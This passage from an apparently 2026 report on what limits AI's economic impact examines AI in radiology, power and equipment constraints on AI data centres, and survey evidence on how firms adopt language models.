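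The models did less well on the new version's main score, which also depends on confidence. A right answer earns more points the more confident it is, a wrong answer given with the same confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. A model that is always fully confident and gets 60 per cent of cases right earns 20 per cent of the maximum. If it answered "I don't know" to half of the cases it gets wrong, it would earn 40 per cent. This matters in a hospital because a model with reliable confidence ratings could handle the easy scans and leave the rest to a doctor.

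Reading the image seems to be the hard part. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that in a study of chest scans published in *Radiology* in August 2026, accuracy rose from 27 to 76 per cent when experts gave the model a written description of the image. An expert's description may already contain much of the diagnosis, so the comparison is a bit unfair. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) found that some systems answered questions about X-rays without using the X-ray, and that radiologists were more accurate than every system on a balanced set of questions. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven leading systems on 32 real cases and concluded that the systems stop reading an image "at the first finding". The researchers chose cases with misleading features, so their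 results don't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

These weaknesses arise partly because general-purpose models have had little access to hospital scans, which are private. Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, trained a fairly small model, Neuro-VL, on nearly a million brain scans from the University of Michigan's hospitals. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by 15.9 percentage points on average. The researchers also tested both models on 320 normal scans. When the question was neutral, GPT-5.4 avoided reporting a significant disease 88 per cent of the time, but this fell to 51 per cent when the question assumed a disease in a particular place. Neuro-VL stayed at 96 to 97 per cent. OpenAI has since released newer models, so the gap may be smaller. Many of the reference answers came from radiologists' own reports, so the results can't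 show whether Neuro-VL reads scans better than radiologists do.

Neuro-VL also shows that missing capability and missing complements can be hard to separate. GPT-5.4 did worse at reading brain scans, possibly because it lacked hospital data. If so, its weaker capability resulted from a complement missing at an earlier stage, permission to use the scans.

### Clearance, payment and liability

Regulators have not held back the narrow tools much. The FDA's list of authorised AI devices reached 1,614 in September 2026, including 1,230 for radiology, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). The agency authorised 18 devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025. All but 61 went through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Unlike makers of new drugs, these makers usually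 don't need a new clinical trial.

The easy route leaves hospitals with little evidence that a tool helps patients. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that MIT researchers could link only 34 of 1,357 authorised AI devices, and 0.3 per cent of those in radiology, to a registered prospective trial (one that follows patients forward from the start).

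The FDA's list counts products, not the hospitals that use them. The Mayo Clinic, a heavy user, had more than 250 AI models in use by 2025, mostly in radiology. It also had 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025). Mayo had the money, scans and specialists to use these tools well, so a lack of resources can't explain why it still needed more radiologists.

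The path to authorisation is much less certain for general-purpose models. Mesko found no authorised device that uses generative AI, the kind that writes text. In August, the FDA (2026) was still asking for comments on how to regulate such devices. In November, it gave "breakthrough" status to software that drafts radiology reports, according to the maker's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). That status can speed up a review but doesn't allow the maker to sell the software.

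Payment rules limit how much hospitals can save by using AI. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Suppose a radiologist's reading costs a hospital $40 and an AI reading costs $5. Using AI alone would save $35. If a doctor must read the scan anyway, the hospital pays $45 unless the AI saves the doctor some time. The hospital breaks even only if the AI cuts the doctor's reading time by an eighth. It is also unclear who would be liable if an AI working alone missed a tumour. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* argues that the law protects radiologists from replacement in ways that few other workers enjoy, which is a good reason not to draw lessons about all jobs from this one.

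A tool must also connect to the hospital's software. To draft a full report, it needs the patient's notes and earlier scans as well as the new image, and hospitals often keep these in separate systems. Some of the more useful products fit into work that radiologists already do. The company Rad AI, for example, makes software that writes the conclusions section of a report, and aims to save each radiologist nearly an hour per shift.

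### A trial with 106,000 women

The best evidence that AI can reduce radiologists' work comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and randomly assigned them to this standard method or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and a second radiologist read only those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes.

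| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The trial was meant to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20 per cent higher than with two radiologists. The rate was 12 per cent lower, a difference of about 11 women between groups of roughly 53,000 each, and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. AI therefore met the standard, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

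The rise in the share of cancers found at screening is more certain, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3 per cent of the time. The benefit to the women is less clear. AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them sooner may save lives, or some of them may never have caused harm; the trial measured the accuracy of screening, not deaths. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by an expert panel, leans towards a real benefit because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

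Interim results had already shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. The usual method takes two readings per mammogram, so a cut of that size means only about one mammogram in eight got a second reading. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the same method would save no readings there.

The full results appeared more than three years after the last woman joined, partly because nobody can count interval cancers until they have had two years to develop. By then the software was old. In Norwegian data, a newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent, but both versions gave it to only about 45 per cent of interval cancers. The researchers suggest that the accuracy of AI working alone on mammograms may have plateaued.

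### Missing capability or missing complements?

For most of the decade, a lack of capability better explains why AI did not take over reading scans. Even if the law had let hospitals use AI without a radiologist in 2020, they would still have needed radiologists, because each tool covered only a few findings. General-purpose models still failed most of the hard cases in September 2025. Hinton's prediction was wrong at five years, and at ten it looks much better for some kinds of scan but still not for the whole range.

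Missing complements explain a narrower result, which is that tools that worked saved so little time. The Swedish trial is fairly close to a clean test of this. The software was good at one task, the screening programme changed who read which scans, and the workload fell by almost half. A hospital that adds a similar tool without changing the rest of its routine mostly gives its radiologists another opinion to check, much as early factory owners gained little from fitting a motor to their old shafts.

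As RADAR and the newest general models approach radiologists' accuracy, the rules on regulatory clearance, payment and liability will probably account for more of any further delay. Comparing countries, as with mobile money in Kenya and Nigeria, could help test this. If one country let AI clear normal scans without a radiologist, and radiologists' workload fell there but not in similar countries, permission would be the likely bottleneck.

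Taking scans also requires imaging technologists, the staff who operate the scanners, and the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 of them, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026). Faster reading would do little for patients there who are waiting for a scan. If it makes scans cheaper, demand may rise and the wait could get longer.

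## Electricity and equipment for AI data centres

The tools that read scans run on specialised chips in data centres, buildings full of computers that need a great deal of electricity. America's largest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on these sites in 2026, about 2 per cent of US output, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). Data centre developers want more electricity than anyone can deliver, whereas many factory owners in 1900 doubted that electric motors were worth the expense. Because the developers can pay for the electricity, their experience shows which bottlenecks money can remove and how quickly.

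The hard part of powering AI data centres is getting so much electricity to one place by a particular date. The Stargate campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abilene, Texas, should draw 1.2 gigawatts (GW) at its peak. One GW is enough for about 750,000 American homes, according to *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026). AI as a whole uses only a few per cent of American electricity, less than lighting does, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI.

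### How a data centre gets connected

A developer first asks the local utility for a certain amount of power by a certain date. Engineers then model the grid with the new site added to check whether any line or transformer would overload, for example on a very hot afternoon or when another line fails. If so, they list the upgrades needed, and the utility and the developer settle who pays. Crews also build a substation beside the site, where large transformers lower the voltage from the long-distance lines to a level the site can use.

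Any of these steps can be delayed. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes a common case in which a utility agrees to supply 500 megawatts in 2027, then moves the date to 2029 because it can't get the transformers or circuit breakers sooner. Utilities also increasingly ask for large deposits, because a developer who cancels would leave them with equipment that nobody needs.

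### Two different queues

An *interconnection queue* is a list of projects waiting for a grid operator to study and approve their connection. Power plants and large electricity users wait in separate queues. The very large totals in news reports usually refer to power plants, so they do not measure AI companies' demand for electricity.

The standard count of power plants waiting to connect to the US grid comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of the July 2026 edition, 2,061 GW of proposed plants and storage were waiting at the end of 2025, 10 per cent less than a year earlier. *The AI race is hitting an energy wall* (Mills, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs put the total at about 2,600 GW in October 2026, more than twice the capacity of the existing grid. That figure is probably old, because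 Berkeley Lab's count peaked at nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023, and PV Tech's *US grid connection backlog, dominated by solar, grows to 2.6TW in 2023* made the same comparison with existing capacity. More recent counts are lower than Berkeley Lab's 2025 figure. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) gives 1,919 GW for June 2026, and S&P Global's *US Interconnection Queues See Natural Gas Surge as Renewables' Share Declines* (2026) gives 1,740 GW.

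Sources agree more closely about the wait. Goldman puts the median time from application to operation at roughly five years, and Berkeley Lab puts it at slightly more than five. Interconnection.fyi found a median of 4.8 years for plants that opened in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5 for those that opened in 2025. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) puts the wait in 2005 at less than 20 months.

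The size of the queue is a poor guide to how much power is coming. By the end of 2025, only 13 per cent of the capacity proposed between 2000 and 2020 was running, and developers had withdrawn 75 per cent. Rule changes also affect the size of the queue. In spring 2026 PJM, which runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, removed 353 old projects that had not reapplied under its new procedure. California's queue halved in three years, which S&P Global (2026) links to similar reforms.

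Even after a project leaves the queue, it may not be built. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that about 57 GW of projects in PJM have cleared their studies. But since 2020, developers there have abandoned about 24 GW of projects that already had signed agreements, largely because of late equipment and problems with permits and finance.

Grid operators also care about how much a plant can reliably supply when demand peaks. PJM counts 78 per cent of a gas plant's capacity as reliable but only 13 per cent of a solar farm's, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the think tank CSIS with data to early 2025. At PJM's rate, the 773 GW of solar in Berkeley Lab's count would provide about 100 GW of reliable capacity. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis expect the United States to add barely 15 GW of reliable capacity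 a year and to have none to spare by 2027.

Figures for large electricity users are much less complete. In Texas, their requests to connect to the grid rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to *US Interconnection Queue Status (2026)*, an online compilation. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that all the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 GW at the time, so many of the Texas projects will surely never go ahead. Their requests still take up engineers' time and make it hard to know what to build.

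### Months for computers, years for power

| Task | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing xAI's first 140-megawatt data centre online | 4 months | Ostrovsky |
| Delivering a gigawatt, as developers usually request | 2 years | Osmonbekov |
| Getting a gas turbine or large transformer, in the past | About 18 months | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Getting either one in 2026 | 3 to 4 years | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
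| Taking a power plant from grid application to operation | About 5 years | American Public Power Association |
| Connecting a data centre in Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years | CSIS |

Utilities are out of practice at building new capacity, because American demand for electricity hardly grew for about 25 years. Equipment makers also remember the bust that followed the last boom. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) recounts that power companies added more than 200 GW of plants between 2000 and 2005, and then demand faded. ABB, one of the largest transformer makers, closed factories and laid off a tenth of its transformer staff. A manufacturer that expands today will lose money if the AI boom ends before its new factory has paid for itself.

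### What electricity adds to the cost of a gigawatt

Gillett says the Abilene campus will cost well over $40 billion for 1.2 GW, or about $33 billion per gigawatt. Assuming everything in it lasts five years, a one-gigawatt site uses up about $6.7 billion of equipment a year. Running at full power all year (8,760 hours), it also consumes 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. The table starts from 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the low end of the range Ostrovsky shows for average US prices since 2000.

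| Price per kilowatt-hour | Equipment, per year | Electricity, per year | Total | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cents | $6.7 billion | $1.3 billion | $8.0 billion | 16% |
| 30 cents | $6.7 billion | $2.6 billion | $9.3 billion | 28% |
| 45 cents | $6.7 billion | $3.9 billion | $10.6 billion | 37% |

Doubling the price of electricity raises the site's total cost by only about a sixth. Waiting for a grid connection is far more expensive. Suppose the site would normally earn just enough to cover its $8 billion of costs, and the chips have arrived but the connection hasn't. The owner has already paid for the chips, so running them is better than leaving them idle as long as electricity costs less than the $8 billion they earn, or about six times its ordinary price.

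If the equipment lasted ten years instead of five, electricity's share at 15 cents would be 28 per cent. Revenue may also be much higher than the example assumes. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) say in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* that selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt. This must be close to the best case, since at that rate the world's 30 GW would have earned $3 trillion a year. Even a small fraction of that revenue would give owners good reason to pay well above grid prices for electricity.

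### Gas engines, turbines and batteries on site

*Behind-the-meter power* is electricity that a site generates for itself and that doesn't pass through the public grid. A gas plant for a gigawatt site typically costs about $5 billion, according to Holbrook and colleagues. Even if the owner scrapped the plant after five years and spent as much on gas as it would have spent on grid electricity, the site in the example would cost only an eighth more to run.

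SemiAnalysis, which sells its data to the industry, counts 75 GW of firm equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centres, though only about 3 GW of computing will run on such power by the end of 2026. OpenAI's 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 gas engines. Developers have turned to engines partly because the large turbine makers have no free slots until after 2030. A buyer who can't wait can purchase another customer's slot, and in one such deal the total cost was 46 per cent above the original price.

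Avoiding the grid brings other delays, as Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico shows. In November 2025 its developers applied for permits to run gas turbines as two separate plants. Each would emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for a federal review that can add years. State regulators objected that caps so close to the threshold were unenforceable, and the public submitted about 7,155 comments. In April 2026 the developers switched to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and would emit about 37 tons. In August the state's Supreme Court halted that permit process too. The gas pipeline was due the same month but had no approved route, and Holbrook and colleagues expect no gas before April 2027.

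Developers also consider permit rules when they choose sites. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its second large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, but put the power plant just across the border in Mississippi, which let the turbines run for up to a year without an air permit. Ostrovsky reports that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in neighbourhoods near the company's first Memphis site after the turbines arrived there.

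A site that isn't connected to the grid must keep its own current steady. At that first site, demand from the chips jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, and swings like these can wear out a turbine's shaft. xAI installed 150 megawatts of batteries to deal with them. Batteries can also store solar power, but most run down within hours. Horton, who used to work on energy policy for the British government, thinks solar panels and batteries could supply a 100-megawatt site but not a gigawatt one, because the larger site needs custom-made high-voltage transformers, which have recently taken five years or more to arrive.

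### Using less at the peak, or building elsewhere

Grid operators build for the few hours when demand is highest, so much of the system has spare capacity the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that data centres could free 76 GW by cutting their annual consumption by 0.25 per cent during those peak hours, equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. For the site in the example, this would waste about $20 million of the $8 billion annual cost, a small price for getting connected a year earlier.

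So far few data centres operate this way. Companies would have to pause the training of new models without losing work, and the rules give them little reason to work out how. According to CSIS's *Power Access for AI*, planners assume that everything draws power at once, and no framework encourages large users to cut demand when power is scarce. But some utilities now offer provisional connections that they can interrupt when the grid is strained. In Texas, regulators have approved two data centres beside existing power plants on condition that the centres cut their use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a request from the grid operator.

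A data centre that trains models does not need to be near its users, so companies can also look for places with more power. Texas connects projects about two years faster than the rest of the country, according to a bill summary from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. Companies can build abroad too, but Goldman expects more than 60 per cent of the growth in data centre power demand between 2025 and 2030 to be in the United States. Building abroad also carries risks. Epoch AI's Josh You warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it probably wouldn't derail the build-out.

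### Memory chips and electricians

Data centres also need memory chips, which phone and computer makers want too. The Federal Reserve economists Carollo and colleagues found that buyers have bid up the price of memory sharply. This makes cheap phones more expensive to produce. Cheap phones allowed mobile money to spread in Kenya, so a shortage caused by one technology can slow the spread of another.

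Skilled workers are harder to hire away from other industries, because there are too few of them and training takes years. SemiAnalysis estimates that American data centre construction will be short of 288,000 workers in 2027. Electricians do about 30 per cent of the work on site. Gas engines need electricians too, so a developer that builds its own power plant can leave itself with fewer electricians for its data centre. Assembling the electrical and mechanical systems in a factory cuts licensed electricians' hours on site by about 85 per cent.

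### Cancelled projects and the November votes

Goldman counted 86 data centre projects that companies had cancelled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026, and linked 76 of them directly to local opposition. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November. New York State had already placed a moratorium on new data centres.

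Many opponents fear higher electricity bills, but the evidence is mixed. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University, whose study Arshad describes, estimate that data centres raised wholesale prices by nearly 20 per cent in California's southern Bay Area in 2025. Wholesale prices make up 30 to 50 per cent of a household bill, so a rise of that size would add 6 to 10 per cent to the bill if utilities passed it on in full. But Ostrovsky cites a Berkeley Lab study in which states with many data centres often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025. Where the grid has spare capacity, a large new customer helps pay for existing lines.

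Feng and You also found that data centres paid $3.1 billion of the $8.3 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused on four grids in 2025. The unpaid $5.1 billion is less than the yearly cost of the gigawatt site in the example, so the companies could afford to pay it. Texas regulators have proposed to stop utilities from using general transmission charges to recover the cost of connecting large users, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*. Such rules might win over voters who worry about their bills, but not those who object to noise or air pollution.

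### A limit, or only a higher price?

CSIS calls electricity the binding constraint on American computing, and says the largest companies could not get enough to run the chips they already had. Jason Tofsky, a banker at Goldman, thinks power is "probably the forever bottleneck". Epoch AI took the other side in a December 2025 newsletter subtitled "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think". Ostrovsky's guide gives some of the reasons. Electricity is cheap compared with chips, so anyone who can afford the chips can probably afford the power. American power generation did not grow for decades, but neither did demand, so that doesn't show that supply can't grow. If no single site can get enough power, companies could train a model across several sites linked by optical fibre.

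The two sides are partly talking about different things, one about individual companies and the other about the whole industry. A company that buys someone else's place in the turbine queue gets its power sooner, but the factory makes no extra turbine, and another project has to wait. So a rich company's access to power depends mostly on what it will pay, while the industry as a whole is limited by what factories can make, at least for a few years. High prices eventually increase supply. The engine maker INNIO expects to expand its capacity from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to around 10 GW by 2030, and Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level.

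Events so far fit Epoch AI's view fairly well. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which would be surprising if electricity had stopped the build-out. Companies can still fall well short of their plans while growing this fast, and many projects are late. Horton cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that builders had started only a third of the 12 GW of data centre campuses planned for the year. SemiAnalysis thinks such reports exaggerate the problem and forecasts a record 21 GW of new US data centres in 2026.

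A hard limit looks more likely in the 2030s. If American AI data centres grew from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030, then grew tenfold again by 2035, they would need 500 GW. Horton points out that this would take more electricity than all American customers buy today. Paying six times the usual price would not produce that many power plants, pipelines and permits in time.

### Better algorithms in place of chips and power

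Companies can also get more from the chips and power they have. S&P Global cites research showing that pretraining, the first and main stage of training a language model, has needed half as much computing about every eight months since 2012 to reach the same level of performance. At that rate, a company needs about an eighth as much after two years. Better algorithms account for a large part of this gain.

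Suppose a company doubles its hardware every year, and better methods let it get eight times as much from each chip after two years. It would then have four times the hardware, for a total gain of 32 times. If it could get no new power and so added no hardware, it would still gain a factor of eight. That is three doublings instead of five, so its progress would slow by two fifths.

However, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and Ostrovsky reports that AI companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run. A shortage of hardware would therefore also slow the search for better methods, and the company in the example would probably gain less than a factor of eight. The same would apply if AI systems ran the experiments.

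The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres used 17 per cent more electricity in 2025 than the year before, even though energy use per AI task is falling faster than it has for any earlier technology. More people are using AI, and agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, need much more computing than chatbots. A company may have enough power to develop a better model but not enough to serve everyone who wants to use it. In the next few years, a shortage of electricity is therefore more likely to limit the use of the best models, or make it more expensive, than to stop their development.

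## Language models in firms, 2023 to 2026

More than a billion people use AI, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Companies use the language models behind such chatbots to draft documents, search files and write software, but the measured effect on the economy is still small. Nobody yet knows whether firms are early in a delay like the one that followed the introduction of the electric motor, or whether language models will matter less than people hope.

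### What the productivity figures show

Carollo and colleagues published their paper in November 2026 but did most of the analysis in June. They found clear effects of AI on US investment and prices, with price rises large enough to push up inflation. The effects on jobs were small and mixed, with some evidence of change among people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. Productivity growth had picked up, but mostly before generative AI spread, so the economists think other causes were probably responsible.

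Later productivity figures look better. In the first official estimate for the third quarter of 2026, reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent. A month later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised this to 4.9 per cent, the highest rate since the third quarter of 2020.

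But an annual rate shows what would happen if one quarter's growth continued for a year. Output per hour rose by about 1.2 per cent in those three months and by 2.4 per cent over the whole year, so it grew at an annual rate of only about 1.6 per cent in the other three quarters. The whole year's growth was hardly faster than the average of 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

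Even a real gain from AI would be hard to see in quarterly figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that American executives expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 2.25 per cent over three years, or about 0.75 per cent a year. The revision to the third quarter's annual rate was larger than that, at 1.3 percentage points. If the executives are right, economists will need several years of data to be confident of it.

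### Why one survey finds 18 per cent and another 78

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found 18 per cent among American firms in the same months. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) compares the Census Bureau's survey with a survey of workers and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of executives.

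| Survey | Whom it counts | Kind of use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US firms, each counted once | AI in any business function | 18% |
| Census Bureau | US firms, weighted by employees | AI in any business function | 32% |
| Workers | US workers | Generative AI at work | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed | US firms, weighted by employees | Language models | 54% |
| Atlanta Fed | US firms, weighted by employees | Any AI | 78% |
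| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | Any AI | 69% |

Weighting matters because most firms are small but most people work for large ones. About 95 per cent of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but together they employ only 27 per cent of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 per cent of the total and employ 56 per cent of workers. If 17 per cent of small firms, 25 per cent of medium-sized firms and 40 per cent of large firms used AI, the average would be 18 per cent with each firm counted equally and 31 per cent with firms weighted by number of employees. The three rates are invented, but the averages they produce are very close to the Census Bureau's two actual results.

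Allen thinks differences in who answers and how firms are counted are probably the main reason the surveys disagree. However, weighting by employees raises the Census figure only to 32 per cent, well short of 78, so the wording of the questions must matter a good deal too. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "any of its business functions", and reported use among manufacturers rose by 7.5 percentage points, to more than two and a half times the previous level. A furniture maker that uses a chatbot only to write advertisements could reasonably answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

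The people answering may also differ in what they count and what they know. Firms in the Census survey may think the bureau wants to hear only about substantial use, and about a tenth of them answer that they don't know. Senior executives should know more about their firms, but they may feel pressure to say they are using AI.

The figures measure different things. The Census Bureau's 18 per cent is the best guide to how many businesses use AI, and the survey of workers is the best guide to how many people use it at work. Allen treats the Atlanta figure as an upper limit on how many workers have access to AI.

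Adoption is rising slowly by the strictest measure. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts adoption at 17 to 20 per cent between December 2025 and early May 2026. TechInformed reports just over 21 per cent for the second quarter, close to what firms had predicted six months earlier.

### An hour and a half a week

How much people use AI explains more than how many use it. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. In November 2025, 41 per cent of American workers used generative AI at work, but only 12 per cent had used it every day in the previous week. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 per cent of the firms the Census Bureau counts as users use AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues,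 2026) calls adoption among US firms "widespread but shallow".

The small effect on the economy is what one would expect from such light use, even if the models work very well. In a rough calculation where each hour with AI replaces two hours of ordinary work, 1.5 hours of use a week saves 1.5 hours, or just under 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. If 41 per cent of workers save that much and the rest save nothing, the average saving is about 1.5 per cent. Spread over the three years from ChatGPT's release to November 2025, that is half a per cent a year, and it raises output only if people spend the saved time on something productive.

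In Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives, 89 per cent said AI had not affected labour productivity at their own firms over the previous three years, and more than 90 per cent said it had not affected employment.

*AI Survey Appendix*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reports larger gains. Executives credited AI with raising labour productivity by an average of 1.8 per cent in 2025, and expected 3 per cent in 2026. If nine in ten of these firms had seen no effect, the remaining tenth would need to have gained 18 per cent on average, which seems far too high. The two surveys' results therefore probably conflict. Baslandze and colleagues report that measured gains lag behind the gains executives perceive, which is one reason to prefer the lower figures.

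### What a firm has to change

Firms can easily buy access to a language model but may struggle to benefit from it. At a dinner for personnel executives described in Peck's *AI's anti-change agents* (2026), one guest had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the money had bought. Others said they might have to redesign entire workflows to benefit from AI. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reports a similar view in its headline.

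An insurer that wants an AI agent to settle small claims for water damage has to give it the policy, the customer's photographs and any earlier claims, which may be kept in three separate systems. Experienced staff may also know things that nobody has written down, such as which plumbers tend to inflate their invoices. Somebody has to connect the systems, write down what the staff know and decide which records the agent may see.

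The insurer must then decide what the agent is allowed to do. Recommending a payment is fairly safe, but sending the money exposes the firm to fraud and costly mistakes. Banks face the same choice, and Peck reports that some are holding back because they fear hackers or having to pay when an agent buys something a customer didn't want.

How the insurer checks the agent's decisions could matter more than how fast the agent works. If staff normally spend 30 minutes on a claim and need 20 minutes to check the agent's decision, the insurer can handle only 1.5 times as many claims. If staff check one claim in four and the agent settles the others alone, average staff time falls to five minutes a claim and the insurer can handle six times as many. To do this, the insurer needs good evidence that the unchecked decisions are nearly always right.

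The firm also needs to settle who is responsible when a claim is handled wrongly. The person who would once have handled the claim never saw it, the manager only set the rules, and the AI supplier's contract may exclude such losses. Until somebody accepts responsibility, it is safest for everyone if a person approves every claim, which brings back the 20 minutes. Radiology departments face the same difficulty when a doctor must sign off every scan.

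Finally, the firm has to use the time it saves. At five minutes a claim, ten people can do the work that 60 did before. The insurer can find other work for the remaining 50, attract more customers or cut jobs. If it does none of these, its productivity doesn't change, because the same number of people settle the same number of claims. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found job cuts linked to AI in only 2 per cent of firms, while 66 per cent of users relied on AI solely to help people with their tasks.

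This helps explain why workers can report gains that their employers never see. A consultant told Peck that almost every company has experienced this. Employees may have a reason to keep quiet about the time they save if they expect the firm to use it to cut their team. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over three years, whereas employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent.

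Most of these changes are the office equivalent of rearranging a factory's machines after the line shafts were removed. They cost less than building a new factory and aren't constrained by an old building, so there is some reason to expect firms to make them faster than manufacturers did.

### More ideas than laboratories can test

Scientists use AI much more than most other workers do, so their experience gives an early view of the effects of heavy use. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they spent on research.

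Some of the saved time goes on checking. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* quotes Codreanu as saying that 46 per cent of the scientists who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking AI output. If the seven hours are a total before checking, such a scientist keeps at most about five. OpenAI's own data are consistent with this. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that the scientists followed up on the AI's answer after about a third of requests, and more often when the task needed more scientific expertise.

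The larger problem is in the later stages of research. About 44 per cent of the scientists in the Google survey said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as physical experiments or data collection, over the past two years. Their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41 per cent and shrunk for about 25 per cent. This is the expected result when a tool speeds up only the early stages. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, told *Scientific American* that laboratory automation is so far mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

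A longer backlog can help a laboratory choose better experiments. One that can run ten a year may learn more by picking the best ten of 50 ideas than the best ten of 12. But this works only if somebody can tell which ideas are promising, and the scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions.

These results are based on scientists' own reports. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, and Google has an interest in the results. Counts of finished experiments or confirmed discoveries would be better evidence than hours saved.

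### Eleven days to rewrite Bun

Software is the clearest case of language models quickly coming into extensive use. Programmers have an advantage over biologists because they can often test a result in minutes, on the same computers that produced it.

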